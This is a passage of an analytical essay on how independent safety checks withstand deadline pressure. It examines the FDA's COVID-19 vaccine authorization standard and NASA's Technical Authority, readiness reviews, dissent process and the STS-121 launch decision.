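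The rule did not specify, however, which volunteers counted towards the median. Pfizer had first enrolled about 30,000 people and later started adding about 14,000 more. By 14 November, 43.9% of everyone who had received the vaccine had passed eight weeks of follow-up, less than the half required. Among those who had enrolled by 9 October, the share was 50.6%. In its briefing document for the December committee meeting, the FDA (2020) used the second group to find that Pfizer had met the standard. That was reasonable, since late arrivals do not weaken the evidence from earlier volunteers, and the group of 37,586 was larger than the trial Pfizer had originally planned. But the agency chose the group after seeing the data, and a more precise criterion would have settled the question in October. The FDA did at least publish its reasoning before the committee met.

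### The early analysis that Pfizer dropped

A second criterion changed just before the election. In a trial like Pfizer's, neither the company nor the volunteers know who has received the vaccine. An independent committee checks the results after a set number of people have fallen ill. Pfizer had planned checks at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis at 164. The journal Science reported that the vaccine had to show 76.9% efficacy at 32 cases but only 58.8% at 120, because chance can distort a small count more easily. With equal groups, 76.9% efficacy allows at most six of the 32 cases among vaccinated people (1 − 6/26 = 0.769).

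Some outside scientists thought 32 cases were too few for a first analysis, and the FDA had strongly recommended more. In October the companies decided to drop the analysis at 32 cases and hold the first one at 62. Kathrin Jansen, who led vaccine research at Pfizer, told Science that infections in the trial were rising so fast that it would soon reach the larger number. While the companies waited for the FDA to approve the change, they stored volunteers' nasal swabs without testing them, because a confirmed 32nd case would have triggered the analysis they wanted to drop. The FDA agreed on 3 November, election day. By the time the laboratory had tested the stored swabs, there were 94 cases. The independent committee met on 8 November, and the companies announced the next day that the vaccine was more than 90% effective.

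Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the news until after the election. The companies denied it, and Science found no evidence that politics had influenced the decision. The change had a good statistical reason. But leaving swabs untested in the last weeks before an election will attract suspicion. The public learned of the change only after the vote, when Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) mentioned it in the press release announcing the result.

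The suspicion persisted into May 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee asked Pfizer about comments attributed to Philip Dormitzer, a former head of its vaccine research, as Aboulenein and Erman reported for Reuters. The committee later subpoenaed him. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Republicans subpoena former Pfizer exec over timing of COVID vaccine clinical tests*, it alleged that Pfizer had slowed down the results "before disclosure became necessary." Dormitzer had already rejected that reading of his remarks, saying in Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* that he and his colleagues had done everything they could to reach the FDA quickly. The stored swabs are consistent with either account. If Pfizer had announced the change in October, with the FDA's reasons, the accusation would have been harder to make.

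An early success might have given Trump something to announce before the election, but the follow-up rule would have prevented an authorization by then.

### From the application to the authorization

The advisory committee had met on 22 October to discuss the standards, before it had any particular vaccine to judge. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020), many members wanted more than two months of follow-up and none recommended less. When the committee took up Pfizer's application on 10 December, the final analysis had found 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group. Efficacy was 95.0%, with an interval of 90.3% to 97.6%, far above the June threshold. The committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention.

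Hahn told Meadows that evening that the FDA had decided to go ahead. The next morning, Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn get the vaccines out "NOW." Meadows called Hahn and, according to press reports, demanded that he resign if the FDA did not act by the end of the day. Hahn gave the Select Subcommittee a more guarded account, recalling a "truncated statement" that might have concerned his job, after which Meadows hung up. The FDA issued the authorization that day, 11 December. Because it had already decided to do so, the call could have affected only the last hours of the timetable.

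### Why the standard held

The two-month figure gave officials something definite to defend. The White House had to ask for a different number, which it couldn't do quietly, rather than just press for a more favourable reading of the evidence. However, the guidance did not have the force of law. Federal law gives the power to authorize to the health secretary, who had delegated it to the FDA and could have taken it back. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee that making the FDA independent of the health department deserved serious consideration, because he thought it "problematic" that others could reverse its scientific decisions.

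Career staff wrote the standard and found a way to publish it. They counted on the advisory committee to apply it whatever the White House did, according to a *New York Times* report in KFF Health News' *White House Stops FDA From Issuing High Vaccine Safety Standards For EUA*. The FDA did not have to follow the committee's advice, but rejecting it would have meant overruling outside experts who had just deliberated in public.

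The strongest protection may have been the companies' control over when to submit, because the FDA could not authorize a vaccine that nobody had submitted. The companies also had a commercial reason to care about trust, since they hoped to sell the product to hundreds of millions of healthy people. Before the guidance came out, Moderna, whose trial was running at about the same time as Pfizer's, had agreed to wait until late November, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines* (2020). A company that expected a rival to reach the market first, or that sold to a government rather than to a wary public, would have less reason to wait.

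The outcome depended partly on luck and character. Hahn held firm over the vaccine only weeks after the plasma authorization, and a different commissioner, or Hahn without that recent embarrassment, might have given way. The timing of the infections also helped. If the autumn wave had come a month earlier, the companies might have announced 90% efficacy in early October, and the FDA would have had to defend waiting several more weeks while people knew an effective vaccine existed.

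### The cost of waiting

The strongest criticism of the two-month rule is that it guarded against possible harm from the vaccine while more deaths from the disease were certain. By 30 November 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 260,000 people in the United States, and deaths were rising. The rule also treated everyone alike, although a nursing-home resident had far more to gain from an early dose than a healthy 30-year-old. The FDA could have authorized the vaccine for the people at greatest risk first, with less follow-up.

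The rule also provided less assurance of safety than it might seem to. Two months of observation can reveal a delayed side effect but not a very rare one. If none of the 18,801 vaccinated people in the FDA's main safety group had a particular reaction, that would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a reaction more common than about one in 6,300. Observing the same volunteers for longer would not have changed that limit.

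The follow-up requirement delayed Pfizer's application by at most 11 days, since the company had no efficacy result until 9 November and applied on 20 November. The early look at 32 cases might have saved some more time, though Pfizer's chief executive said on 27 October that the trial had not yet reached that number. The FDA's review took another three weeks, and Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days before the United States did.

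The number of deaths caused by an 11-day delay depends mainly on how many doses were ready. Suppose that 3 million of the most vulnerable people could have been protected 11 days sooner, that one in 1,000 of them would otherwise have died of COVID-19 in that time, and that the vaccine would have prevented nine in ten of those deaths. The delay would then have caused 2,700 deaths. These figures are invented, and a tenth as many doses would mean a tenth as many deaths, but any realistic figures would give a real loss of life.

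Defenders of the delay reply that a vaccine saves only the people who take it. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. Suppose that 100 million people would accept the vaccine after a careful review, and that it would save one in 1,000 of them over the following year. If distrust led 2.7% of them to refuse it, as many people would die as from the 11-day delay in the first example. That makes the reply plausible, but nobody can observe how many Americans would have refused a vaccine authorized by the FDA in early November, and many refused the one it authorized in December. The argument is also easy to abuse, since an agency could defend almost any delay by appealing to public trust. It is most persuasive for a short delay with a fixed end, like the one the two-month rule imposed.

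### Sputnik V

Russia approved its vaccine before starting the large Phase 3 trial. On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that the health ministry had registered Sputnik V, which a state institute in Moscow had tested on 76 volunteers. Interim Phase 3 results published in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put its efficacy at 91.6%. Outside scientists questioned some of the data, but the published evidence indicated that the vaccine worked.

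Nobody could have known in August that the vaccine would work, so a good result does not vindicate the decision. Many vaccines that look promising in small trials fail in large ones. The four-month lead in registration brought mostly publicity, because mass vaccination in Russia started in December, about when it did in the United States. By the end of July 2021 Russia had fully vaccinated less than a fifth of its population, compared with nearly half in the United States. The early approval may have made Russians more reluctant to be vaccinated, but an older distrust of the authorities also contributed, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

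### The FDA's protections since 2020

The FDA has continued to change its vaccine criteria through dated documents. *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2022) lists in its introduction the versions it replaced, from October 2020, February 2021 and May 2021, so readers can trace each revision.

The staff's position looks weaker. In 2024 a House subcommittee alleged that the FDA had rushed the full approval of Pfizer's vaccine in 2021 to meet a deadline from the Biden White House. In its report, as quoted in The Federalist's *Biden Admin Ignored Vaccine Safety Protocols To Fast-Track Its Covid Shot Mandates* (2024), the subcommittee claimed that Marks and the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, "removed the experts who voiced concerns." This was a Republican-led panel reporting on a Democratic administration, the reverse of the 2022 report, and its account rests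 on a less detailed public record than Hahn's testimony provides. If the account is accurate, Marks protected the standard in 2020 but helped to override doubts about a deadline a year later.

Marks resigned in March 2025 under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In May, without first consulting the advisory committee on the new standard, the agency's new leaders announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65 would generally need new placebo-controlled trials. The change was public, dated and stricter than what it replaced, so it did not relax the criteria to save time. But a new administration had just installed the officials who made it, and publishing their decision could not prevent it, only make it visible.

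## Giving safety engineers authority outside the project: NASA's Technical Authority

In 2020, career scientists at the FDA wrote the vaccine standard, and the officials who wanted an early authorization could not easily rewrite it. At NASA, by contrast, a Shuttle manager with a launch date to meet could also set technical requirements, judge whether the hardware met them and waive the ones it failed. After the Columbia accident, NASA created the Technical Authority to take those powers away from project managers. Engineering, safety and medical officials outside a project's chain of command now rule on its technical requirements.

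### Recommendation R7.5-1

The idea for NASA's Technical Authority comes from recommendation R7.5-1 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which called for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" for the Shuttle. The authority would write the technical standards for every part of the programme, and nobody else could grant a waiver from them. It would own the failure analyses and hazard reports, look for trends, and study hazards that arise only when several systems act together. It would also decide whether an event was an anomaly and check for itself that a Shuttle was ready to launch.

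An outside waiver authority could have refused Lawrence Mulloy's O-ring waivers. The foam strike of October 2002 didn't require a waiver, but an authority that also decided what counted as an anomaly could have demanded an explanation for it before the next launch.

The Board wanted NASA Headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. A manager who pays for safety work can limit it by buying fewer hours of analysis, without overruling anyone, and people seldom judge whoever pays them harshly. In terms of the earlier arithmetic of signatures, separate funding is meant to make an insider count as an outsider. Its drawback is that officials who don't bear the consequences of a delay have little reason to avoid false stops, so someone else has to weigh those consequences.

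The Board required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the next launch, but not to have the authority in place by then. It also asked NASA to report to Congress each year on its progress.

### Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

The Board took its models largely from the US submarine force. One was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for every nuclear propulsion plant in the fleet, from design to disposal. The Board admired how Naval Reactors staff documented the reasoning behind each technical requirement, so that a later manager who wanted to relax one could find out why it existed. It also admired how leaders there asked for minority opinions and, if nobody offered one, expected managers to examine the question harder themselves.

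The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, twice as long as a president's, under a 1982 executive order that Congress wrote into law in 1984. The term can end early only if the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy both agree. A president could press them to agree, but removing a director over a missed date would take some effort and attract attention. R7.5-1 adopted the principle of separate funding but not the fixed term.

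Naval Reactors is also an awkward model because it develops and buys the reactors it judges, and so is responsible for their cost and schedule. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, is closer to what the Board proposed.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving trials on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel. It found 14% below standard. If the untested joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with about 420 defective joints. Investigators believed that at least one of them failed and let in seawater.

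SUBSAFE covers only the systems that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Under it, a programme manager controls cost and schedule, a technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office audits compliance. The programme manager can choose the cheapest or fastest option the technical authority has approved, but cannot add another. Certification depends on records of measurements and tests that someone else can verify, so a missing record counts against the submarine even if the work was good.

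Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the SUBSAFE programme's record to the House Science Committee in October 2003. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and was not SUBSAFE certified.

The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should, because many of the 16 were small, primitive boats from the early decades. The end of the Second World War is a fairer starting point. From then until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost a submarine every six years on average. Cochino was lost to a battery explosion and fire, Stickleback to a collision, and then Thresher sank. Only Thresher seems to have sunk because of the kind of defect that SUBSAFE is meant to catch. The Navy also changed its submarines, training and operations after 1963, so we can't tell from the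 record how much of the difference is due to the certification rules, or distinguish the effect of the technical authority from that of the auditors.

A more direct test came in January 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision wrecked its bow and killed one sailor, but the hull held, and the crew surfaced and returned to Guam. This is good evidence that the certified systems worked, but weaker evidence that the same arrangement would work at NASA. The Navy certifies many similar vessels against a stable list of requirements, while much of a new spacecraft has no such history.

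### The warrant holders

NASA's first version of the authority, in 2004 and 2005, was a network of individual experts. The Administrator delegated power over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, who passed it to "technical warrant holders." Some held a warrant for a system, such as the Shuttle orbiter or the International Space Station, and others held one for an engineering discipline across the agency. Each warrant was issued to a person, so a successor did not inherit it.

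Warrant holders could not report to a programme manager, and they charged their time to a Headquarters fund. They relied on "trusted agents" at the centres for data. They had the same authority as the programme manager on questions of human safety, and disputes between the two went to Headquarters. The programme manager decided everything else.

NASA had also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems. They supply evidence to the people who rule on requirements but cannot grant or refuse waivers. The centre's requests could also carry little weight. Before the first flight after Columbia, NASA was building more than 20 computer models of the risk from debris and other hazards, in many cases without first defining what each had to do. Ralph Roe, who led the centre, formally asked for a pause to evaluate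 them. According to Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, managers ignored the request, although the centre later carried out limited reviews. These observations come from seven members of the panel that assessed NASA's response to the Board.

*Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), by Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how the warrant system might fail. It sets out what the authority had to achieve and who was responsible for each part, from Congress down to contractors' engineers. It then identifies about 250 risks by considering how each of those people could fail.

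They simulated the Shuttle programme as a set of linked quantities, including the launch rate, the safety budget, staff experience and the authority's standing, to see how such risks would interact over the years. They ran the simulation 200 times with different assumptions about the authority. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority stayed effective and kept risk down for a long period. In the others, it improved quickly and then collapsed, and accidents followed. Losing credibility made it harder for the authority to recruit good engineers and influence managers, which weakened it further.

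The three-quarters figure depends on the range of assumptions the modellers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances. More usefully, the simulation showed that the same organisation chart could lead to either outcome. It also suggested that outstanding waivers are a late warning sign, because they pile up only after risk has risen. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier signal.

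### Griffin's change

NASA gave up the warrants soon afterwards. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at the NASA centres. Centre directors, engineering managers and each project's chief engineer now held it. Griffin explained the arrangement to senior staff in e-mails the following spring.

Griffin described three certificates before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements, if met, made the flight safe. The programme manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and the safety office would certify that the programme manager had complied. The programme would keep control of the mission's goals. Engineers could argue that a programme was making a bad technical choice, but the programme's leaders would decide unless the Administrator's office overruled them, which Griffin said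 would be "a big deal."

NASA had good reasons for the change. A handful of warrant holders could not know the hardware as well as the departments that worked on it every day, and an engineer in one of those departments might have come to see safety as the warrant holders' job. A requirement assigned to a department would still have an owner after any one expert retired. Griffin was also dealing with some engineers' mistaken belief that they owned every requirement, including the mission's performance goals.

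The main argument against Griffin's arrangement is that it moved the authority closer to the work it judged. The engineering departments that supplied staff to design and analyse a project's hardware now also decided whether that hardware needed a waiver. A centre also depends on projects for much of its work, so its director has a reason to keep the managers of a large programme happy. The arrangement kept engineers out of the programme manager's chain of command but did less to separate their interests from the programme's. Warrant holders had fewer ties to the programme, but they also had less direct knowledge of the work.

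### How a waiver works

NASA still uses the basic structure of the system that Griffin introduced. The *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (NASA, 2020; amended December 2023) describes three authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. All three come from the Administrator. Engineering and safety authority passes through the Associate Administrator, NASA's most senior civil servant, to the Chief Engineer and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance respectively, and then to the centre directors. The Chief Health and Medical Officer receives medical authority directly from the Administrator. Each line continues down to selected individuals at the centres, who are funded from outside the programmes.

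Suppose a valve must work 1,000 times without failing, but a project has tested it only 600 times as a promised launch date approaches. The project manager cannot change the requirement and has to ask the organisation that set it for a waiver, normally through the engineering authority, which can refuse, agree, or agree on condition that technicians replace the valve after each flight. Managers at the next level up must hear of the request in good time, and they can let the decision stand or overrule it. NASA keeps a record of every waiver it grants.

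If the untested valve could endanger a crew, NASA's project-management rules require three further decisions. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits. The astronauts, or someone who speaks for them, must consent to take it. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk. If the technical authority does not agree, the dispute can rise through the formal dissent process to the Administrator, who may decide to fly anyway. Griffin did so in 2006 with the Shuttle mission STS-121, against the advice of his Chief Engineer and his safety chief.

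The authority therefore cannot guarantee a stop, but it can force a decision by someone senior who knows about the objection. No such decision took place before Challenger's last launch. The handbook also leaves the programme manager responsible for the safe conduct of the project. This prevents managers from treating safety as somebody else's task, but it makes the same person responsible for both the schedule and the risk.

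| Matter | The Board's 2003 recommendation | NASA's arrangement as amended in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | Only the authority can grant them | The authority rules on requests, but higher managers can overrule it |
| Money | Directly from Headquarters | From outside the programmes |
| Location | A new, separate authority for the Shuttle | Officials in the engineering, safety and medical organisations |
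| Anomalies | The authority decides what counts as one | Not among the authority's main functions |
| Launch readiness | The authority verifies it independently | The authority gives an independent view of technical risk |

NASA departed most from the Board's design in how it handles anomalies. A programme that can classify an unexpected event as routine may never have to ask for a waiver.

### NASA's review of its own system

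In February 2017 NASA started an internal review of whether the Technical Authority was meeting the Board's intent. The review originally recommended narrowing the range of programmes or work that the formal authority covered. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior managers met to discuss the results in April 2018 and, after comments from across the agency, kept the range as it was.

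They also kept independent funding, but asked the Chief Financial Officer to determine the minimum core of the authority that needed it and to look for possible overspending and for gaps, especially in the medical authority. Fifteen years after Columbia, NASA had no agreed list of the posts this funding was meant to keep independent. They also wanted NASA's documents corrected to show where the money actually came from.

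Two other instructions dealt with uncertainty about who decides. One was to clarify the roles of the authorities across the agency, including the Johnson Space Center director's role in accepting risk to crews. The other was to explain to staff how to escalate a disagreement, and to shorten the process where that made sense. Managers also asked for a plan to keep younger employees aware of the lessons of Challenger and Columbia, since few of them would have worked through either accident.

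The decision memo does not state whether the system met the Board's intent. Senior managers kept the structure, which suggests they thought it good enough, but they had supervised it for years and were hardly neutral. A stronger review would have reported how many waivers the authorities had refused, how often higher managers had overruled them, and whether refusals became rarer as launch dates approached. NASA would have much of this information, because its rules require a record of each waiver it grants.

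### The 2026 reorganisation

NASA (2026) announced on 22 May that the Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as Chief Engineer. Centre directors would continue to report to him. The mission directorates, which run the programmes, would report directly to the Administrator, Jared Isaacman.

Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, presented the change as closer to what the Columbia board had wanted. He argued that Kshatriya could give more objective technical advice once he no longer oversaw the programmes. The argument has some merit, because one official previously oversaw both the programmes and the engineers who checked them, and the new arrangement gives the two groups separate reporting lines below the Administrator.

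Combining the posts of Associate Administrator and Chief Engineer also removes a step in appealing an engineering dispute. The Associate Administrator used to delegate engineering authority to a separate Chief Engineer, so both could hear a dispute before it reached the Administrator. Now one man holds both posts and also oversees the centres. The next person above him is the Administrator, who directly supervises the programme on the other side of the dispute.

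The change matters because Administrator Isaacman is determined to return astronauts to the lunar surface before President Trump leaves office in January 2029, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Administrators have always had the last word on safety disputes and have often had a schedule to defend, but there are now fewer independent people between an engineer who objects and the Administrator.

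At the Kennedy Space Center, engineering and safety authority is also delegated through a director with a political background. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that Brian Hughes, whom Isaacman appointed in May, had no aerospace background and had led Trump's presidential campaign in Florida. The engineers to whom the director delegates authority would normally make the technical rulings, so his appointment need not change them. But an engineer who wanted to hold a launch would be working for someone with close ties to the president who wants the launch to go ahead.

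Other parts of the reorganisation could strengthen the authority. Isaacman promised to fund the centres' essential skills and facilities regardless of their current missions. If he does, centre directors would depend less on the goodwill of any one programme, which would answer the main objection to Griffin's version. The post of safety chief also remains separate from Kshatriya's, and NASA's June 2026 leadership list shows Nathan Vassberg holding it.

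Isaacman gave Kshatriya 60 days, until about 21 July, to recommend ways to strengthen the authorities while preserving their independence. He also asked whether to create an Operations Technical Authority, which would represent flight controllers and others who run missions. The review had to include the views of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, but Kshatriya had just begun to lead the system he was reviewing.

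Early opinion was favourable. Scott Pace, a former NASA official who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, told SpacePolicyOnline that the reorganisation looked reasonable and reflected past lessons. In October the Advisory Panel praised Isaacman's changes in general, while preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plan for the first landing. Neither opinion draws on a case where the new Chief Engineer had to oppose the Administrator over a date.

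### Money, staff and risks that need no waiver

Funding from Headquarters protects engineers from a programme manager but not from a cut to the whole agency. In NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), the White House proposed $18.8 billion for 2026, 24% less than the $24.8 billion Congress had provided for 2025. Congress sets the final amount, and Isaacman wrote in May 2026 that NASA had the resources it needed. But engineers funded through the annual budget still depend on the politicians who promise the dates.

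The authority also depends on people who know enough to challenge a project's figures. NASA's handbook treats their skills and training as necessary for the system to work. In 2025 nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of NASA's civil servants, signed up to leave under the federal government's deferred-resignation programme. A department can lose its most experienced reviewer without the loss showing in the organisation chart or in the signatures on waivers.

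Some dangers never reach the Technical Authority because no single requirement covers them. If a lander, a spacesuit and a docking system each met all their requirements, nobody would need a waiver to fly all three together for the first time. In February 2026 the Advisory Panel judged NASA's plan for its first Moon landing in half a century too risky, mainly because the flight would attempt so many things for the first time. Two days later Isaacman added a test flight in Earth orbit, as CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays* reports. He called the panel's points fairly obvious and said he and the panel had not really collaborated.

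The current plan has a similar gap. According to SpacePolicyOnline, NASA requires one uncrewed test in which a lander touches down on the Moon and restarts its engine, but it does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit before it carries a crew. Because that test isn't required, the project can skip it without a waiver. An authority that can only rule on exceptions is therefore weaker than one that helps decide at the start what a project must prove.

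### Whether culture matters more than structure

Critics of structural remedies argue that managers who want to meet a date will find a way around any authority, and that NASA's real problem is its habits. The preparations for the first flight after Columbia support this view. Crippen and colleagues list 14 changes to the launch date between the accident and the launch in July 2005. Each new date was never more than a year away, so engineers kept choosing solutions they could finish quickly. Several told the panel they would have designed things differently if they had known they had two years.

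One such choice concerned ice that could form on a pipe outside the fuel tank, break off and hit the orbiter. The programme decided not to fit a heater to the first two tanks and relied on a simple drip guard instead. Doubts about the guard persisted, and eventually NASA had to roll the Shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater.

The attitude to paperwork was no better. At a certification review in February 2005, a senior programme manager remarked that items did not need certification to fly and that the programme could get waivers even for the safety certificate, and nobody at the table objected. The fuel-tank project listed the gaps in its testing in a "Verification Limitations Document" and argued that this removed the need for waivers. Elsewhere, staff avoided writing down a requirement in case they could not meet it. Crippen and colleagues blamed weak leadership and a lack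 of accountability, and thought NASA had implemented the Board's recommendations one by one while missing the reasons behind them.

In February 2026, Isaacman wrote that the most troubling failure in Boeing's Starliner flight was in "decision making and leadership", not in the hardware, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump's NASA Goon Blasts Space Agency for Astronaut Disaster*. By then the Technical Authority had existed in some form for about two decades.

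Supporters of structural change can reply that the Board never saw structure and culture as alternatives. It wrote that NASA's culture had to change and offered its recommendations, including R7.5-1, as steps towards that. A manager who has to persuade an independent engineer will prepare a better case than one who can sign the waiver alone, and after some years this may become a habit. Naval Reactors had both structure and culture. Its director had a protected term, and by 2003 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its own people. Crippen and colleagues noted in 2005 that NASA's human spaceflight programmes did not use the accident as a case study.

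The episodes of 2005 also had partly structural causes. Managers who leave a requirement unwritten, or list a defect in a document that needs no waiver, escape the authority's jurisdiction. A rule could close that gap by making projects agree on requirements with the authority before they build anything, and by letting the authority decide what counts as a departure. The critics are right that leadership matters, because someone would still need the courage to enforce the rule.

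Accidents are too rare for one programme's safety record to show whether a change in authority worked. After 2003, the Shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights safely even if nothing had improved ((111/113)²²).

A NASA Administrator can reorganise the Technical Authority by administrative decision. Griffin moved it into the centres, and Isaacman combined two of its senior posts. Both had defensible reasons, but an Administrator facing a political deadline could reorganise it for a worse reason. No law gives NASA's Chief Engineer security comparable to that of the director of Naval Reactors, whose eight-year term only Congress can change.

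## Running the readiness review and hearing dissent

A Technical Authority official who doubts that a vehicle is safe needs a place to say so and someone who has to answer. At NASA, that place is mainly the flight readiness review, usually held about two weeks before the scheduled launch. *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes the review as a chance to confirm that teams have dealt with the technical questions from earlier reviews and to raise any remaining concerns. By then the launch date is public and the crew has trained for it, so anyone who objects to the vehicle is also challenging the date.

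### From the first review to the launch

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) covers the capsules that SpaceX and Boeing build to carry crews to the International Space Station. The company must show that its system is ready, and NASA checks the evidence. For an ordinary mission, the process starts at least four months before launch, when the company reports on any new or unfinished certification, including its hazard reports and what it has done about past anomalies. NASA chose that timing so that late design changes would come up before it settled on a launch window.

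Closer to launch, the manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program chairs a programme-level review. The company reports first and has to show that all its systems have passed their checks, that the crew has trained, that any unfinished work has a schedule, and that it has documented the remaining risks for someone to accept. NASA's offices follow, each reporting on the part of the system it has examined. The Technical Authorities and the directorate that represents the astronauts also report.

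Each office endorses statements about the work it is responsible for and records an exception if it cannot fully meet a statement's conditions. Unlike a waiver, an exception means only that the office cannot yet vouch for something, and managers hold a special meeting before launch to close it. At the end of the review, the chair goes through the open items, asks each board member to concur, and invites discussion of any formal dissent.

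The head of NASA's space operations then chairs an agency-level review. Its board includes the Chief Engineer, the safety chief, the chief medical officer, the directors of three NASA centres and the company's manager. If the members agree, NASA and the company formally accept the remaining risk, and NASA signs the certificate of flight readiness.

The launch can still be stopped after that. Company and NASA managers meet again at a launch readiness review, where they jointly decide whether to proceed. A mission management team must then approve any departure from the launch rules and any risk above the level that the agency review accepted. For uncrewed launches, NASA signs the certificate later, at the end of a launch readiness review held no later than the day before launch, and takes one more poll before committing. An advantage of signing later is that fewer items remain open. A crew's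 return from the Station is a separate go/no-go decision with its own two reviews.

### How formal dissent works

NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that someone judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which uses the process's name from before 2020, lists three choices for a team member: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and dissent. Dissenters should normally raise their concern while the team is still deliberating, so that the decision-maker hears it before deciding.

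The Technical Authorities guide each dissent through the system, and the final appeal is to the Administrator. NASA also requires dissents to be reported to at least two levels of management above the original decision, and each centre to keep a list of its dissents and their outcomes. The two-level rule is useful because the manager directly above a project often has the same launch date to meet.

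But engineers can use this route only after a decision. Weeks earlier, an engineer who thinks the analysis is going wrong can only argue in the meetings.

### Who chairs, who speaks first and who must prove what

The chairs of both readiness reviews run the organisations that want to fly. This makes sense for accepting risk, since the official who wants the mission should have to answer for its dangers. It works less well for drawing out bad news, because the chair also decides how long to discuss each problem and when to take the poll. A safety official could chair the technical discussion instead, with the responsible manager taking over for the decision.

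Letting the company speak first suits a system in which it has to make the case for flying, but it means everyone hears the company's interpretation of the evidence before any other. NASA's plan gives the Technical Authorities their own presentation at the agency-level review of a test flight. It does not do so for an ordinary mission, so their chiefs, who sit on the board, have to respond to someone else's summary. A chair can reduce the influence of the company's account by collecting written positions before the meeting and polling the most senior members last.

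The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose test results are unclear for three flights in ten. All three stop if the project has to prove safety, but they fly on the same evidence if the reviewers have to prove danger. Under NASA's plan, the company bears the burden and gets no certificate unless its system meets the requirements. A launch date can shift the burden to the reviewers even when the written rule stays the same, as Thiokol's engineers found the night before Challenger's last launch.

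### STS-121: two no-go votes

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief and its Chief Engineer both voted against launching the Shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121 because foam could break off the external tank. On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a piece weighing about a pound had broken off a wind deflector on the tank. NASA removed the deflectors, which left the ice/frost ramps, lumps of foam around 37 metal fittings on the tank, as the main concern.

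Engineers had found cracks where thick foam lay on top of other foam. According to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible, which could do catastrophic damage depending on where and when they hit. Replacing the ramps was not simple, because a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam, Spaceflight Now reported.

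The two-day readiness review filled a room for about 250 people. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the Chief Engineer, wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres supported them and called the risk unacceptable. Every other member of the board voted to go. William Gerstenmaier, who took the poll, said afterwards that the engineers had disagreed among themselves and that it would be wrong to describe the split as one between engineers and managers.

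Wayne Hale, the Shuttle programme manager, also wanted to fly, but he had placed the ramps at the top of the official risk chart because he thought the danger too great for him to accept alone. Harwood reports that no Shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated as an unacceptable risk. The decision went to Griffin as Administrator, who explained his reasons at a press briefing recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006).

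Griffin disputed the "probable/catastrophic" rating itself. The Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and had never lost an orbiter to them, so he doubted that a loss was probable in the remaining 16 or so flights. The strength of this argument depends on what "probable" meant, and accounts differed. In *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (2006), Harwood explained it as probable over the remaining 17 flights, but five days later he wrote that it meant over about 100 flights.

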